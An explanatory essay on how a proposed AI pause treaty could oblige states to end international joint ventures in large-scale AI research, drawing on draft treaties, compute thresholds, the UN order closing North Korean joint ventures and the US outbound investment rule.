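# Treaty Duties to End International Joint Ventures in Large-Scale AI Research

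## Pause treaties and the proposal to end joint AI research

A pause treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would stop AI development above a stated level until they judge it safe to resume. No such treaty is in force, but campaigners and researchers have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies or governments will build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in most fields, and lose control of it.

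A pause treaty could include a termination duty, which would oblige each member state to end existing international joint ventures in large-scale AI research and allow no new ones. A joint venture here means an undertaking in which two or more partners contribute resources and share control, through a common company or by contract alone. None of the drafts described below can be shown to contain the duty in these words, so it is best treated as a type of provision that negotiators could add.

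### Parties to a treaty and parties to a venture

Descriptions of such ventures may refer to "state and non-state parties", a phrase that is easy to misread. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies most of the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. It defines a party as a state that has agreed to be bound and to which the treaty already applies. Such a state is called a State Party. A state that has not joined is called an outside state or, in the Convention, a third state.

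A "non-state party" is a company, university, foundation or private person that has joined a venture. It cannot join a treaty of this kind. Suppose that a ministry in a State Party, a university in an outside state and a private chip company set up a joint laboratory. All three are parties to the venture, but only the ministry's state is a party to the treaty. The treaty binds the other two partners, if at all, through some state's domestic law. A government can also be a partner in the laboratory without joining the treaty.

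At least one drafter has mixed the two meanings. Law Insider, a website that collects contracts and clauses, lists a *Treaty on the Moratorium of Large Scale AI Capabilities Research and Development* (2023) whose full title continues "between Sovereign States and non-state actors of Earth". Companies could sign such a document, but they would not become parties to a treaty in the Vienna Convention's sense, and a government would still need its own legislation to hold them to it.

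### Training runs, FLOP and model weights

Developers make an AI model by passing large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and changing those numbers step by step until the network's output improves. This process is called a training run. The weights make up the working model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it and run the model elsewhere.

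The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and ten reach 10^22 in the same time.

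### The drafts

In April 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, announced a *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities*. The brief, inspired by Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for "a general moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities research and development". It also listed the shutdown of large chip clusters, a ban on quantum computers in any AI work, national laws making it a crime to develop artificial general intelligence, and an international oversight body. Entries were limited to ten pages and due by 15 July. The brief does not mention joint ventures or foreign partners.

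The brief set its size limit at 500 million parameters. One reader pointed out at the time that this was smaller than GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training a 500-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the 10^24 limit that a later draft adopted. Under the brief's limit, "large-scale" research would include much ordinary university work, and a duty to end joint research would fall on collaborations that nobody regards as dangerous.

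Nik Samoylov, who organised the competition, counted 43 entries, and the Campaign for AI Safety told readers that all of them were available online. In August 2023 it gave first place to Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee, second to Ketan Aggarwal and third to Kanishk Kumar Singh. The winning texts could not be accessed, so it is unverified whether any of them had a joint-venture clause. Only fragments of possible entries are available. Law Insider's *Common Contracts* page lists a draft moratorium treaty dated 15 July 2023, the day of the deadline. Its *Prohibition on Quantum Computers in AI Activities Clause Samples* page reproduces an article under which "participating nations" would ban quantum computers from AI activities during the moratorium. Both look like competition entries because they follow the brief closely, but neither page names an author.

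*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a more lawyerly text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, followed in November 2023. It borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, drops the parameter count, and caps computing power at two levels. Each State Party would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, and regulate those above a lower Danger Threshold. The ban on transfer most plainly applies across borders, since a State Party could not let one of its laboratories give a finished system above the Moratorium Threshold to a partner abroad.

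*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends oversight rather than an initial ban. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A general duty to end joint ventures would fit poorly with this arrangement, because a venture could continue until the institutes stopped it.

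The most detailed draft came in November 2025 from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and dangerous research while keeping today's AI applications available. The draft prohibits training above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for training between a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents nuclear non-proliferation as the model, with signatories giving up a technology that would be catastrophic if it spread unchecked.

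A closely related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors call the numerical thresholds best guesses. Several of its provisions bear on joint research:

- A "training run", under Article II, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, so partners could not escape the limit by sharing only the later stages of the work.
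- Article IV empowers a new international agency, the ISIA, to monitor declared runs, to obtain copies of the model as training proceeds, and to order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.
- Article VIII creates a category of Restricted Research, which covers better methods for making frontier models, techniques for training across scattered or consumer hardware, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. A venture could fall under this article without ever training a large model.
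- The notes to Article VI explain that a member may sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to other members but not to outside states or other entities.

The two drafts count FLOP differently. Miotti and Wasil's treaty text defines the unit as a 32-bit operation. The book-site draft uses the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher. If two countries wrote different definitions into law, partners in those countries could get different totals for the same shared run.

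### Where governments stand in October 2026

Governments have adopted nothing close to these drafts, and no pause treaty is in force. MIRI's design depends on the participation of the United States, which has spoken against the general idea. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, its speaker rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules*. Washington's tone on safety has shifted since, though not towards a treaty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech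 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November. Neither arrangement, as reported, obliges anyone to stop a training run or leave a joint venture.

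### Would a general ban already cover joint ventures?

If a pause treaty came into force, a government lawyer might object that a duty to end joint ventures adds nothing to it. A joint venture has to do its training somewhere, and a treaty that forbids training above a limit forbids it whether one company does it or four partners share it.

This is close to right when every partner and every data centre is in a State Party. Each state stops the work on its own territory, and the venture has no work left that exceeds the limit. It survives only as a shell company with a bank account, staff contracts and perhaps a copy of the model weights. The partners could revive it later or move it, which is a fairly modest reason to care about the shell.

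The case for a separate duty rests mainly on joint ventures in states outside the treaty. In a hypothetical case, State A has joined the treaty and State B has not. A's sovereign wealth fund and one of its universities together own half of a laboratory in B, under an agreement that A's science ministry signed. The laboratory plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold. A pays for much of the run and supplies researchers and chips. Because no training takes place in A, A can enforce a strict ban at home and still help produce the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent.

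Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 requires each party to prevent nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water at any place under its "jurisdiction or control". A second paragraph bars each party from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" such tests anywhere. The negotiators would not have needed that paragraph if a ban at home had been enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule against assisting anyone in a prohibited activity. But the precedent also suggests that a general ban on assistance would be a simpler remedy than a duty to terminate joint ventures.

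The size of the gap depends on each draft's wording. The general obligation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would require State A to "prohibit" development and possession above the cap. The sentence has no territorial limit, but a state prohibits things through its laws, which it can normally enforce only on its own territory. If A received a copy of the finished model, the ban on possession would apply. Paying for the run and lending researchers are harder to fit under any of the listed words, since A could say that B's laboratory was the developer. The draft's definition of a whistleblower also suggests a territorial reading, because it covers a person who reports to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. To qualify, an engineer in A who knew about the laboratory would have to report to the agency or to B, the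 government with the least reason to act, rather than to A's own authorities.

The book-site draft leaves State A less room. Article I requires each Party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which would not cover the laboratory in B. But each Party also promises not to develop superintelligence, or seek to develop it, "by any means", and not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward" it. Those promises have no territorial limit. A ministry that signs the joint venture agreement and a state fund that finances the work are arguably engaging in such activities wherever the chips are located. Each Party must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other members to prevent development in non-member states. It is hard to see how A could honour that duty while owning half of the laboratory.

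The duty is weaker for private partners, because a state can "permit" only what it has the power to forbid. A can forbid its own university to take part, but it may not be able to forbid a subsidiary that one of its companies has incorporated in B, since international law generally treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated. Adding the word "control", as in the 1963 treaty, would not settle this, because in that treaty the word refers to places, not ownership. Drafters who wanted the duty to cover foreign subsidiaries would have to state that in the text.

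The redundancy objection is therefore partly right. It fails if the treaty only bans training at home. If the treaty has a text like Article I or a broad rule on assistance, the objection is mostly right that a termination duty would forbid nothing new. The duty would still change what has to be proved. Under an assistance rule, State A can argue that its stake is a passive investment, or that the laboratory's present work is under the limit and the 10^25 run is only a plan. Under a termination duty, the issue is whether the venture still exists after the deadline, which other members can check more easily. The drawback is that the duty may also close ventures that were doing nothing dangerous.

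A clause that named only joint ventures might also seem to permit a looser partnership with the same people and the same chips, because lawyers often infer that whatever a list omits is allowed. When the UN Security Council ordered states to close joint ventures with North Korea in resolution 2375 of 2017, it named "cooperative entities" as well, and a duty to end joint AI research would probably need a similar second term.

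## The order to close joint ventures with North Korea

The closest existing rule to a termination duty is paragraph 18 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017), adopted nine days after a North Korean nuclear test. It ordered states to close existing joint ventures with North Koreans within 120 days and to permit no new ones. The order did not concern AI, and its purpose seems to have been mainly financial, since the projects it singles out for possible exemption are public utilities that make no profit. But its drafters had to settle many of the questions that a termination duty would raise, and UN investigators later examined how governments applied it.

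### Research first, then companies

The Council reached the order in three steps over about nine months, starting with research. On 30 November 2016 it adopted resolution 2321. Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375* reprints the text with a commentary. Paragraph 11 required every UN member to suspend scientific and technical cooperation involving people or groups "officially sponsored by or representing" North Korea, except for medical exchanges. Other cooperation could continue only after a decision that it would not help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes. In nuclear science, aerospace engineering and advanced manufacturing, the Council's sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, had to make that decision. In every other field, probably including computer science, the government concerned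 could decide for itself and had only to notify the committee beforehand.

This paragraph is closer in subject to joint AI research than the joint-venture order is. It also applies whatever legal form the cooperation takes, so two institutes that only shared data and staff would have had to stop. The phrase about official sponsorship is its weak point as a model. The phrase excludes few North Korean scientists, because few work independently of the state. But most large AI developers are private companies, so a pause treaty that copied the phrase would not cover them.

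The second step was resolution 2371, adopted on 5 August 2017 and reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). It required states to prohibit new joint ventures and cooperative entities with North Koreans, and the expansion of existing ones "through additional investments", unless the committee had approved them in advance. Existing ventures could continue at their current size, but resolution 2375 withdrew that permission five weeks later.

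States could use the same sequence in a pause treaty, freezing new ventures and new investment first and negotiating closure afterwards. Partners would then have less opportunity to sign agreements or install chips before the deadline. Investors would also have reason for caution, since a company that relied on the August rule had only five weeks before the Council changed it.

### The wording of paragraph 18

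States must prohibit the "opening, maintenance, and operation" of the ventures, both "new and existing". The word "maintenance" would cover the kind of shell company described earlier, which is maintained but arguably not operating. A termination duty that only required partners to stop joint research would not cover it.

The order applies to "joint ventures or cooperative entities", but the resolution defines neither term. The two terms resemble a distinction in Chinese law at the time between equity joint ventures, in which partners hold shares, and cooperative joint ventures, which partners organise by contract, though nothing in the resolution confirms the link. The missing definitions later caused more trouble than anything else in that paragraph of the resolution.

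The order covers joint ventures with any North Korean entity or individual, "whether or not acting for or on behalf of the government". This is much broader than the 2016 rule on research. Officials do not have to show that a restaurant owner or a software engineer works for the North Korean government. A similar phrase in a duty to end AI joint ventures would cover private companies and universities without requiring proof of state control.

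States must stop the prohibited conduct "by their nationals or in their territories". A state therefore has to stop its own nationals from taking part wherever the venture is, and stop any venture on its territory whoever owns it. In the earlier example, State A would have to make its wealth fund and its university leave the laboratory because they are its nationals.

If a company from one country held its stake in a North Korean venture through a subsidiary incorporated in another, it is unclear whether paragraph 18 required the first country to act. Paragraph 11 of the same resolution, on transfers of goods between ships at sea, has a longer formula that adds persons subject to a state's jurisdiction and entities incorporated in its territory, but paragraph 18 leaves these out. The uncertainty hardly mattered in 2017, because the second country was almost certainly a UN member and had the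 same duty. Under a pause treaty, the second country might be an outside state with no duty, so drafters would have good reason to use the longer formula.

States had 120 days from the resolution's adoption, until 9 January 2018, to close existing joint ventures. A venture could not continue merely because it predated the resolution. The Council treated other existing commitments differently. Importers with signed contracts for North Korean textiles had 90 days to bring the goods in, and North Korean workers whose contracts were already final could still receive work permits.

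The sanctions committee can approve ventures case by case, and non-commercial infrastructure projects are the main candidates. If it refuses, the state has 120 days from the refusal to close the venture. It is unclear whether a venture must close if its application is still pending on the original deadline. Read strictly, the text requires closure because the committee has not approved the venture. A more generous reading would let the venture stay open until the committee decides, and for another 120 days if it refuses, which would reward late applications. Drafters of a termination duty with an approval procedure should specify which reading applies.

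Case-by-case approval has an advantage over a general exemption, which parties can interpret to suit themselves. Earlier in 2016 the Council had restricted North Korean coal exports but allowed sales "exclusively for livelihood purposes", and buyers could in effect decide what that meant. Rathbone and Jeydel call the exemption "subjective and potentially unlimited" and explain that the Council replaced it with a cap and monthly reporting after concerns about abuse. An exemption for "safety research" in a pause treaty could have the same problem, since most AI laboratories could describe some of their work that way.

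Finally, paragraph 18 exempts the existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea, and the Rajin-Khasan port and rail project with Russia, which may operate solely to export Russian coal. China and Russia can both veto Council resolutions. The text gives no reason for the exemptions, but it seems very unlikely that both went to projects with veto holders by coincidence. Large AI powers would have similar leverage over the terms of a pause treaty.

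### Claims by the North Korean side, and reports by states

A North Korean partner who lost a business might sue the partner who closed it. Paragraph 23 of resolution 2375 deals with this by stressing that states should ensure that "no claim shall lie" where the sanctions prevented someone from performing a contract. It covers claims by North Korea, any person or entity in the country, people and organisations on the sanctions lists, and anyone claiming on their behalf.

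The Council "decides" that states shall close the ventures, but it only "emphasizes the importance" of blocking claims. A court would therefore normally need a domestic law before it could dismiss a suit on this ground. The paragraph on claims also does not cover a Polish or Ugandan partner who loses money. Whether such a partner can recover anything depends on compensation law.

It would be difficult to make a pause treaty this one-sided. North Korea had defied the Council for more than a decade, so few governments objected to leaving its companies without a remedy. But if a university in an outside state had joined an AI laboratory in good faith, its government could reasonably ask why the university should lose both the laboratory and the right to sue.

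Paragraph 19 required UN members to report within 90 days on the "concrete measures" they had taken, and afterwards whenever the committee asked. The first reports were due on 10 December 2017, a month before the closure deadline, so a government could report on time that it had issued an order while every venture on its territory was still open. If a treaty imposes a duty to end joint ventures, a second compulsory report after the deadline would take little extra work and would be more informative than the first.

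### China's closure order

China issued its order on 28 September 2017, seventeen days after the resolution. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2017) and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce announced that it applied to equity and cooperative joint ventures in China, and also to companies that North Koreans owned outright. A wholly owned company has no second partner and is not a joint venture in the usual sense, so China read paragraph 18 broadly within its own borders. Provincial commerce departments and business registries had to supervise the closures, and companies could apply for exemptions through the commerce departments.

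The order required Chinese enterprises to close joint ventures with North Korean partners outside China "in accordance with" the resolution, but it repeated the 120-day limit only for companies inside China, as IBTimes UK's *China orders the closure of 'all North Korean companies' within its borders* noted. The reference to the resolution arguably applied the same limit to ventures abroad. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a Chinese provincial registry can remove companies only from its own register, not from one in Pyongyang.

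The non-proliferation researcher Catherine Dill documented one closure in China in *A Note on China's Implementation of UNSCR 2375* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018). She translated a penalty decision against Peifu Electronic Technology, a Beijing company that made fingerprint-identification systems and their software. The company had not cancelled its registration by 9 January. On 16 January the Beijing registry notified it of its right to a hearing. The company did not respond, and the registry revoked its business licence on 22 January. The company could ask for an administrative review within 60 days or go to court within six months.

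The legal basis was ordinary company law. Once the registry had established that the order applied to Peifu, the company's offence was failing to deregister, and officials did not have to prove what it had sold or to whom. This supports the argument that a duty to terminate is easier to enforce than a duty not to assist. But the decision ended only the company's right to trade. It did not deal with the software or the engineers who wrote it, which would be the most important assets in an AI venture.

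Dill had not seen such a notice before but expected there were others. She also wondered how China had been tracking companies with North Korean links. By 16 May 2018 the registry's website no longer showed the decision or the company's registration details, so outsiders could not use the site to count closures.

Hong Kong took more than 120 days just to change its law. In September 2017, Beijing instructed Hong Kong to apply resolution 2375, according to *《2018 年聯合國制裁（朝鮮民主主義人民共和國）（修訂）規例》* (2018), a Hong Kong government briefing for legislators on its amended North Korea sanctions regulation. The amended regulation, which also covered four other resolutions, took effect on 22 June 2018, more than five months after the deadline for closing joint ventures.

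### Ventures that stayed open

The best evidence on compliance comes from the UN Panel of Experts, a group of up to eight investigators who worked for the Security Council's sanctions committee. For its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), the panel sent 15 governments lists of possible joint ventures and cooperative entities. All but Cambodia, Malaysia and Malta replied. Argentina, Japan and Singapore showed that the businesses on their lists did not exist, did not operate or had no North Korean ties. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported that more than 200 ventures were under investigation. Nobody can calculate a closure rate from these figures, because the lists contained suspected ventures and the panel cautioned that only some of the cases met its standard of evidence.

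China told the Panel that all North Korean-invested companies registered in China had closed, as had all Chinese-invested ventures in North Korea "that were approved and put on records" by Chinese authorities. The claim about ventures in North Korea does not cover any that were never registered. An annex to the report lists 35 restaurants and hotels in China among the businesses under investigation, though the list does not show that each was open or had a North Korean owner.

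A business can continue after its foreign partner leaves, as a shop in Pyongyang did. MINISO, a retail chain with its headquarters in China, had licensed the shop to a North Korean company called Korea Jinhwa through a Hong Kong subsidiary. MINISO gave the Panel documents to show that it had ended the contract on 15 August 2017. In July 2018 the shop was still open. It used the name "Jinhwa", had MINISO's interior and sold goods from several foreign brands. If MINISO's account is right, it did what a termination duty would require and the business continued anyway. An AI laboratory in an outside state could continue more easily than the shop, since its remaining partners would keep the chips and the model weights and would need no further deliveries to run the model.

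The most serious dispute was with Russia, over the undefined terms "joint venture" and "cooperative entity". Russia argued that a company whose sole founder was a North Korean was a Russian limited liability company, so it was neither of these. It added that in Russian law "no such form of legal person exists" as a joint venture. By this argument, paragraph 18 applied to almost nothing in Russia. The Panel disagreed and named eight North Korean organisations that owned or co-owned such companies in Russia, including the Academy of Medical Sciences.

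One of the eight was the construction company GENCO, which owned a firm on the island of Sakhalin together with a Russian national. On 29 June 2018, nearly six months after the deadline, the firm changed its registered name from Joint Russian-Korean Enterprise "SAKO RENMA" to "SAKORENMA". The Panel still found GENCO among its owners, and according to records, the firm had bid for and won supply contracts with Russian state agencies that same month. Partners in an AI venture could also quickly rename it without ending their shared ownership.

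Australian law prohibits a joint venture or cooperative entity "(however described)" with a North Korean person or entity, as Australia explained in its reply to the Panel. The ban also covers entities that North Koreans own or control. Under that wording, a company cannot avoid the ban by changing its name or legal form. The Panel asked the sanctions committee to clarify the terms "joint venture" and "cooperative entity", and recommended that governments have their company registries list every firm with a North Korean director or shareholder.

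Such a search may not reveal who really owns a company. Thailand replied that Thai citizens owned all of the company operating one Pyongyang-branded restaurant. They may have been the real owners, or they may have been holding it for someone else. The Panel said in its discussion of Uganda that North Korean companies commonly use foreign nationals to keep North Koreans' names off incorporation papers.

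Elsewhere the order took effect late or only in part. Poland reported that a Polish-Korean shipping company had closed on 19 June 2018, more than five months after the deadline. It also confirmed that North Koreans were the main shareholders of two other firms, one of which employed 42 North Koreans when inspectors visited in 2018. The Panel concluded that at least one of the three companies had breached paragraph 18.

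Uganda's government acknowledged a joint venture between the National Housing and Construction Company and MKP, a Malaysian-North Korean group that the Panel linked to North Korea's intelligence service. Uganda said that the relationship had ended in 2014, after the housing company had paid about $3.6 million in advance and MKP had failed to complete the work. It was suing to recover the money and said it could not dissolve MKP's local company while the case continued. This difficulty is plausible, since a creditor wants the debtor to keep existing, but it could also serve as an excuse for delay. A termination duty would need a way to close a venture without extinguishing the claims against it, for example by handing the company to a court-appointed liquidator.

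The UN Panel of Experts (2020, 2021) listed joint ventures among the channels it was investigating for North Korea's access to international banking, at least three years after the Security Council had ordered states to close them.

### The end of the Panel

The Panel needed the Council to renew its mandate, and Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. NK News' *50 nations stress need for North Korea sanctions monitoring after UN panel* (2024) reported that the Panel disbanded at the end of April, after fifteen years, and that the United States, South Korea and Japan were among 50 countries calling for monitoring to continue. In October 2024 eleven governments, including those three, announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the work outside the UN. The team has no mandate from the Council, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

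Paragraph 18 has no expiry date, so states still have to keep the ventures closed after the veto, but the UN no longer has an independent body to check whether they do. Russia had hosted some of the ventures that the Panel complained about. A pause treaty could avoid this weakness by creating the inspectorate itself, as the MIRI draft does with its proposed agency, so that no single member could end inspections by refusing to renew a mandate.

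### A Council order and a treaty obligation

The UN Charter made the order legally binding. The Council acted under Chapter VII, which allows it to respond to threats to international peace, and used Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so Malta and Uganda had to close their ventures even though neither had a seat on the Council. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties, so a state could not use an investment treaty that protected the foreign partner as a reason to keep a venture open.

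A pause treaty would have neither advantage. It would bind only the states that joined, and it would not override their existing trade and investment treaties, so they would have to resolve any conflicts in the treaty's text or in later litigation. Partners in an AI laboratory could also move to a state outside the treaty, whereas a joint venture with North Koreans had no lawful place to move because every UN member had to prohibit it.

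Russia voted for resolution 2375, as did every other member of the Council, but then read the joint-venture clause so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. Russia's consent and the binding authority of the Charter did not prevent this, and a clear definition might have helped more than either.

The two rules also differ in that Paragraph 18 applies because of who the partner is, while a termination duty would apply because of what the partners do together. A registry official who finds a North Korean shareholder has found a prohibited venture, whatever its business. But a registry entry that reads "software development" does not show whether the partners are planning a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Officials could narrow the search to companies with shareholders from more than one country, but the list would still be very long, and most of the companies on it would be harmless.

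The North Korean case is good evidence that partners rename ventures, that governments exploit loose definitions and that closures run late, because none of these problems depends on conditions peculiar to North Korea. It is weaker evidence of how well inspectors could find AI ventures. It also does not show how hard governments would fight to keep them, since most of the North Korean businesses were small, while a joint AI laboratory could be worth billions of dollars to its host.

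The Council might be able to order all states to close joint AI ventures, as it has used Chapter VII against an activity before. Resolution 1540 of 2004 names no target country and obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar order on AI would bind states outside a treaty and remove the safe havens that the treaty leaves open. Resolution 2375 would not supply a ready-made legal basis, because paragraph 12 states that the resolution "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law". The Council would have to find that large-scale AI research threatens international peace, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each block the decision.

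## What counts as an international joint venture in large-scale AI research

The Security Council never defined "joint venture" in its order on North Korea, and Russia used the gap to let companies partly or wholly owned by North Koreans stay open. A termination duty would need a definition that governments could not evade so easily but that did not cover ordinary trade and scholarship. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site defines training runs and chip clusters but not joint ventures, so drafters would have to write that definition themselves.

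### Four tests

A workable definition could require independent partners from at least two states, pooled contributions, shared control, and large-scale research. The duty would not cover an undertaking that lacked any one of these.

It can be hard to decide which state a partner comes from, because a company may be registered in Singapore, have its head office in Shanghai and have most of its shareholders in California. The US Treasury Department's outbound investment rule (2024) treats a company as Chinese if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run in China, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. The department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a company outside China that counts as Chinese because six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens. A treaty could use the same indicators.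 Some companies would then have two or three nationalities, which does little harm if the purpose is only to find ventures that cross borders.

The partners also have to be independent of each other. Google DeepMind's London laboratory and its Californian parent are separate companies in two countries, but one set of owners controls both, so the laboratory is a firm's own foreign branch and not a joint venture. The treaty's general limit on training would apply to it anyway. (China's closure order of 2017 did include companies that North Koreans owned outright, but its purpose was to cut off a particular country.)

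Partners pool contributions when they put money, chips, data, staff or model weights into a common project instead of exchanging them for a price. This excludes most commercial deals. A university that buys chips, licenses a model or rents cloud computing pays an agreed sum, and the seller keeps the money whether or not the research succeeds.

Control is shared if each partner has a say in what the project trains or in who receives the weights. The size of a stake is a poor guide to this, because an investor with 5% of the shares and no board seat has no such say unless it has some other power, such as a veto over the research budget. Similarly, under the US rule, a loan counts as an investment if it gives the lender a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.

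When two professors in different countries write a paper together, they pool their work and jointly decide what goes into it. They arguably meet the first three tests, so only the test of scale keeps ordinary co-authorship outside the duty.

MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP seems a better starting point for the duty than the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, provided that the duty covers planned runs as well as runs in progress. At the higher limit, the duty mostly covers ventures whose main activity the treaty would forbid anyway, while the lower limit would also stop foreign partners from doing together what either could do alone with approval. One argument for the lower limit is that joint projects spread skills and model weights to more countries. However, a joint run under inspection is no more dangerous than a national run of the same size, and two governments would be watching it.

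Computing power should not be the only measure, because a venture could find a much more efficient training method without a large run. Under Article VIII of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, the new agency would sort Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. No member could assist Banned Research, and assistance would include funding, hosting, teaching and "facilitating collaboration". This is probably the closest the draft comes to a duty to end joint ventures, and it applies whether or not the collaborators share ownership or control.

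A treaty might define an international joint venture in large-scale AI research as an undertaking in which independent partners from two or more states pool resources and share control. The undertaking would also have to train, or plan to train, a model above the treaty's limit, or carry out research that the treaty bans.

### A narrow definition or a functional one

That functional definition depends on what the partners do, not on the legal form of their relationship. The US-China Business Council proposed a narrow legal definition when the Treasury was drafting its investment rule (USCBC, 2024). It asked the department to limit "joint venture" to "a legal entity jointly owned by two or more independent persons" and set up for a project or a continuing business. Others who commented on the rule wanted it to cover only purchases of shares, or only newly created companies.

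Under a narrow definition that covers only companies, partners know whether the rule applies to them and officials can tell whether they have complied, because a company has a registration number, a list of shareholders and a date on which it ceases to exist. But partners can avoid the rule by signing a contract instead of forming a company, which is presumably why the Security Council added "cooperative entity".

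The functional definition closes that route but makes it less certain which arrangements count. Two laboratories that exchange staff, share a dataset and discuss their training plans every month may not know whether they share control. One commenter worried that the Treasury's rule would cover "any business relationship", and a vague treaty clause would raise the same worry in many more countries.

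Drafters could combine the two approaches by presuming that a jointly owned AI company is a joint venture unless its owners show that it does no large-scale research. For partners without a company, the government would have to show that they pool resources and share control. Officials could then start with the company register, and the definition would still cover partners who had not registered a company.

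### The US outbound investment rule

The US outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, already connects joint ventures to amounts of training compute. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and restricts American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI.

Among other transactions, it covers entering a joint venture, "wherever located", with a Chinese person or company if the American partner knows that the venture will engage or plans to engage in a listed activity. So a laboratory that an American and a Chinese company set up in Abu Dhabi is covered just as one in Beijing would be.

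The compute thresholds apply to the AI system that the venture develops:

- Above 10^23 operations, the American partner must notify the Treasury.
- Above 10^25 operations, the transaction is prohibited.
- If the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA, the prohibition starts at 10^24.

The rule covers ventures that develop AI for certain uses, whatever the size of the training run. The American partner may not join a venture to build AI for military use or mass surveillance, and must report one that intends its system for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

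MIRI's report, by Barnett, Abeyta and others, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese-American venture could train a civilian model of that size after only notifying the Treasury, though the run would be four times the Strict Threshold. The Treasury's rule would not apply if the partner were French. The rule depends both on who the partner is, as the North Korean order does, and on what the partners do, as a termination duty would.

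The Treasury Department declined to define "joint venture" and relied on the plain English meaning, which it took to be an arrangement in which two parties contribute capital or assets and share profits and losses. It added that a licence, sale or barter of goods and services would not ordinarily be a joint venture. Its guidance treats consulting and procurement contracts the same way, unless the parties use them to evade the rule.

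The reference to profits and losses would leave a serious gap in a pause treaty, because research partners often have no profits to share and some give the finished model away. Shared control is a better test for them, although it is harder to prove than a clause on dividends.

The rule also exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its grantees and contractors. A treaty could not copy this exemption, because governments would be among the most important partners in the ventures the treaty was meant to end.

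### What the American partner has to know

Most duties under the rule depend on the investor's knowledge, which takes three forms: actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that it is highly probable, or reason to know it. The third form prevents an investor from avoiding these duties by not asking questions. The Treasury looks at what the investor knew or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". It considers whether the investor questioned the partner, sought written assurances, checked databases and noticed evasive answers.

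An earlier version of the rule would have applied if the American merely intended the joint venture to do restricted work. The Treasury dropped this because one partner may intend work that the venture itself does not plan to do. The final version depends on what the American knew about the venture's own plans when joining it.

A knowledge standard of this kind is a fair basis for fining a company, but it would be a poor basis for the termination duty. A state has to end a venture because of what the venture does, even if every partner was honestly mistaken about it. The treaty could leave the question of what partners knew to the national laws that set penalties.

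The larger difference is that Part 850 applies when the American partner enters the venture and does not cover the ordinary activities of ventures that already existed when it took effect. A partner that makes a proper inquiry on entry has no continuing duty to watch for changes. Suppose two companies set up a translation business in 2025 and decide in 2027 to train a model using 10^25 operations. The American partner may have done nothing wrong, although buying more shares in the venture at that point could be a new transaction under the rule. A termination duty has to cover both existing ventures and later changes of plan, so its drafters could borrow Part 850's thresholds but not its timing.

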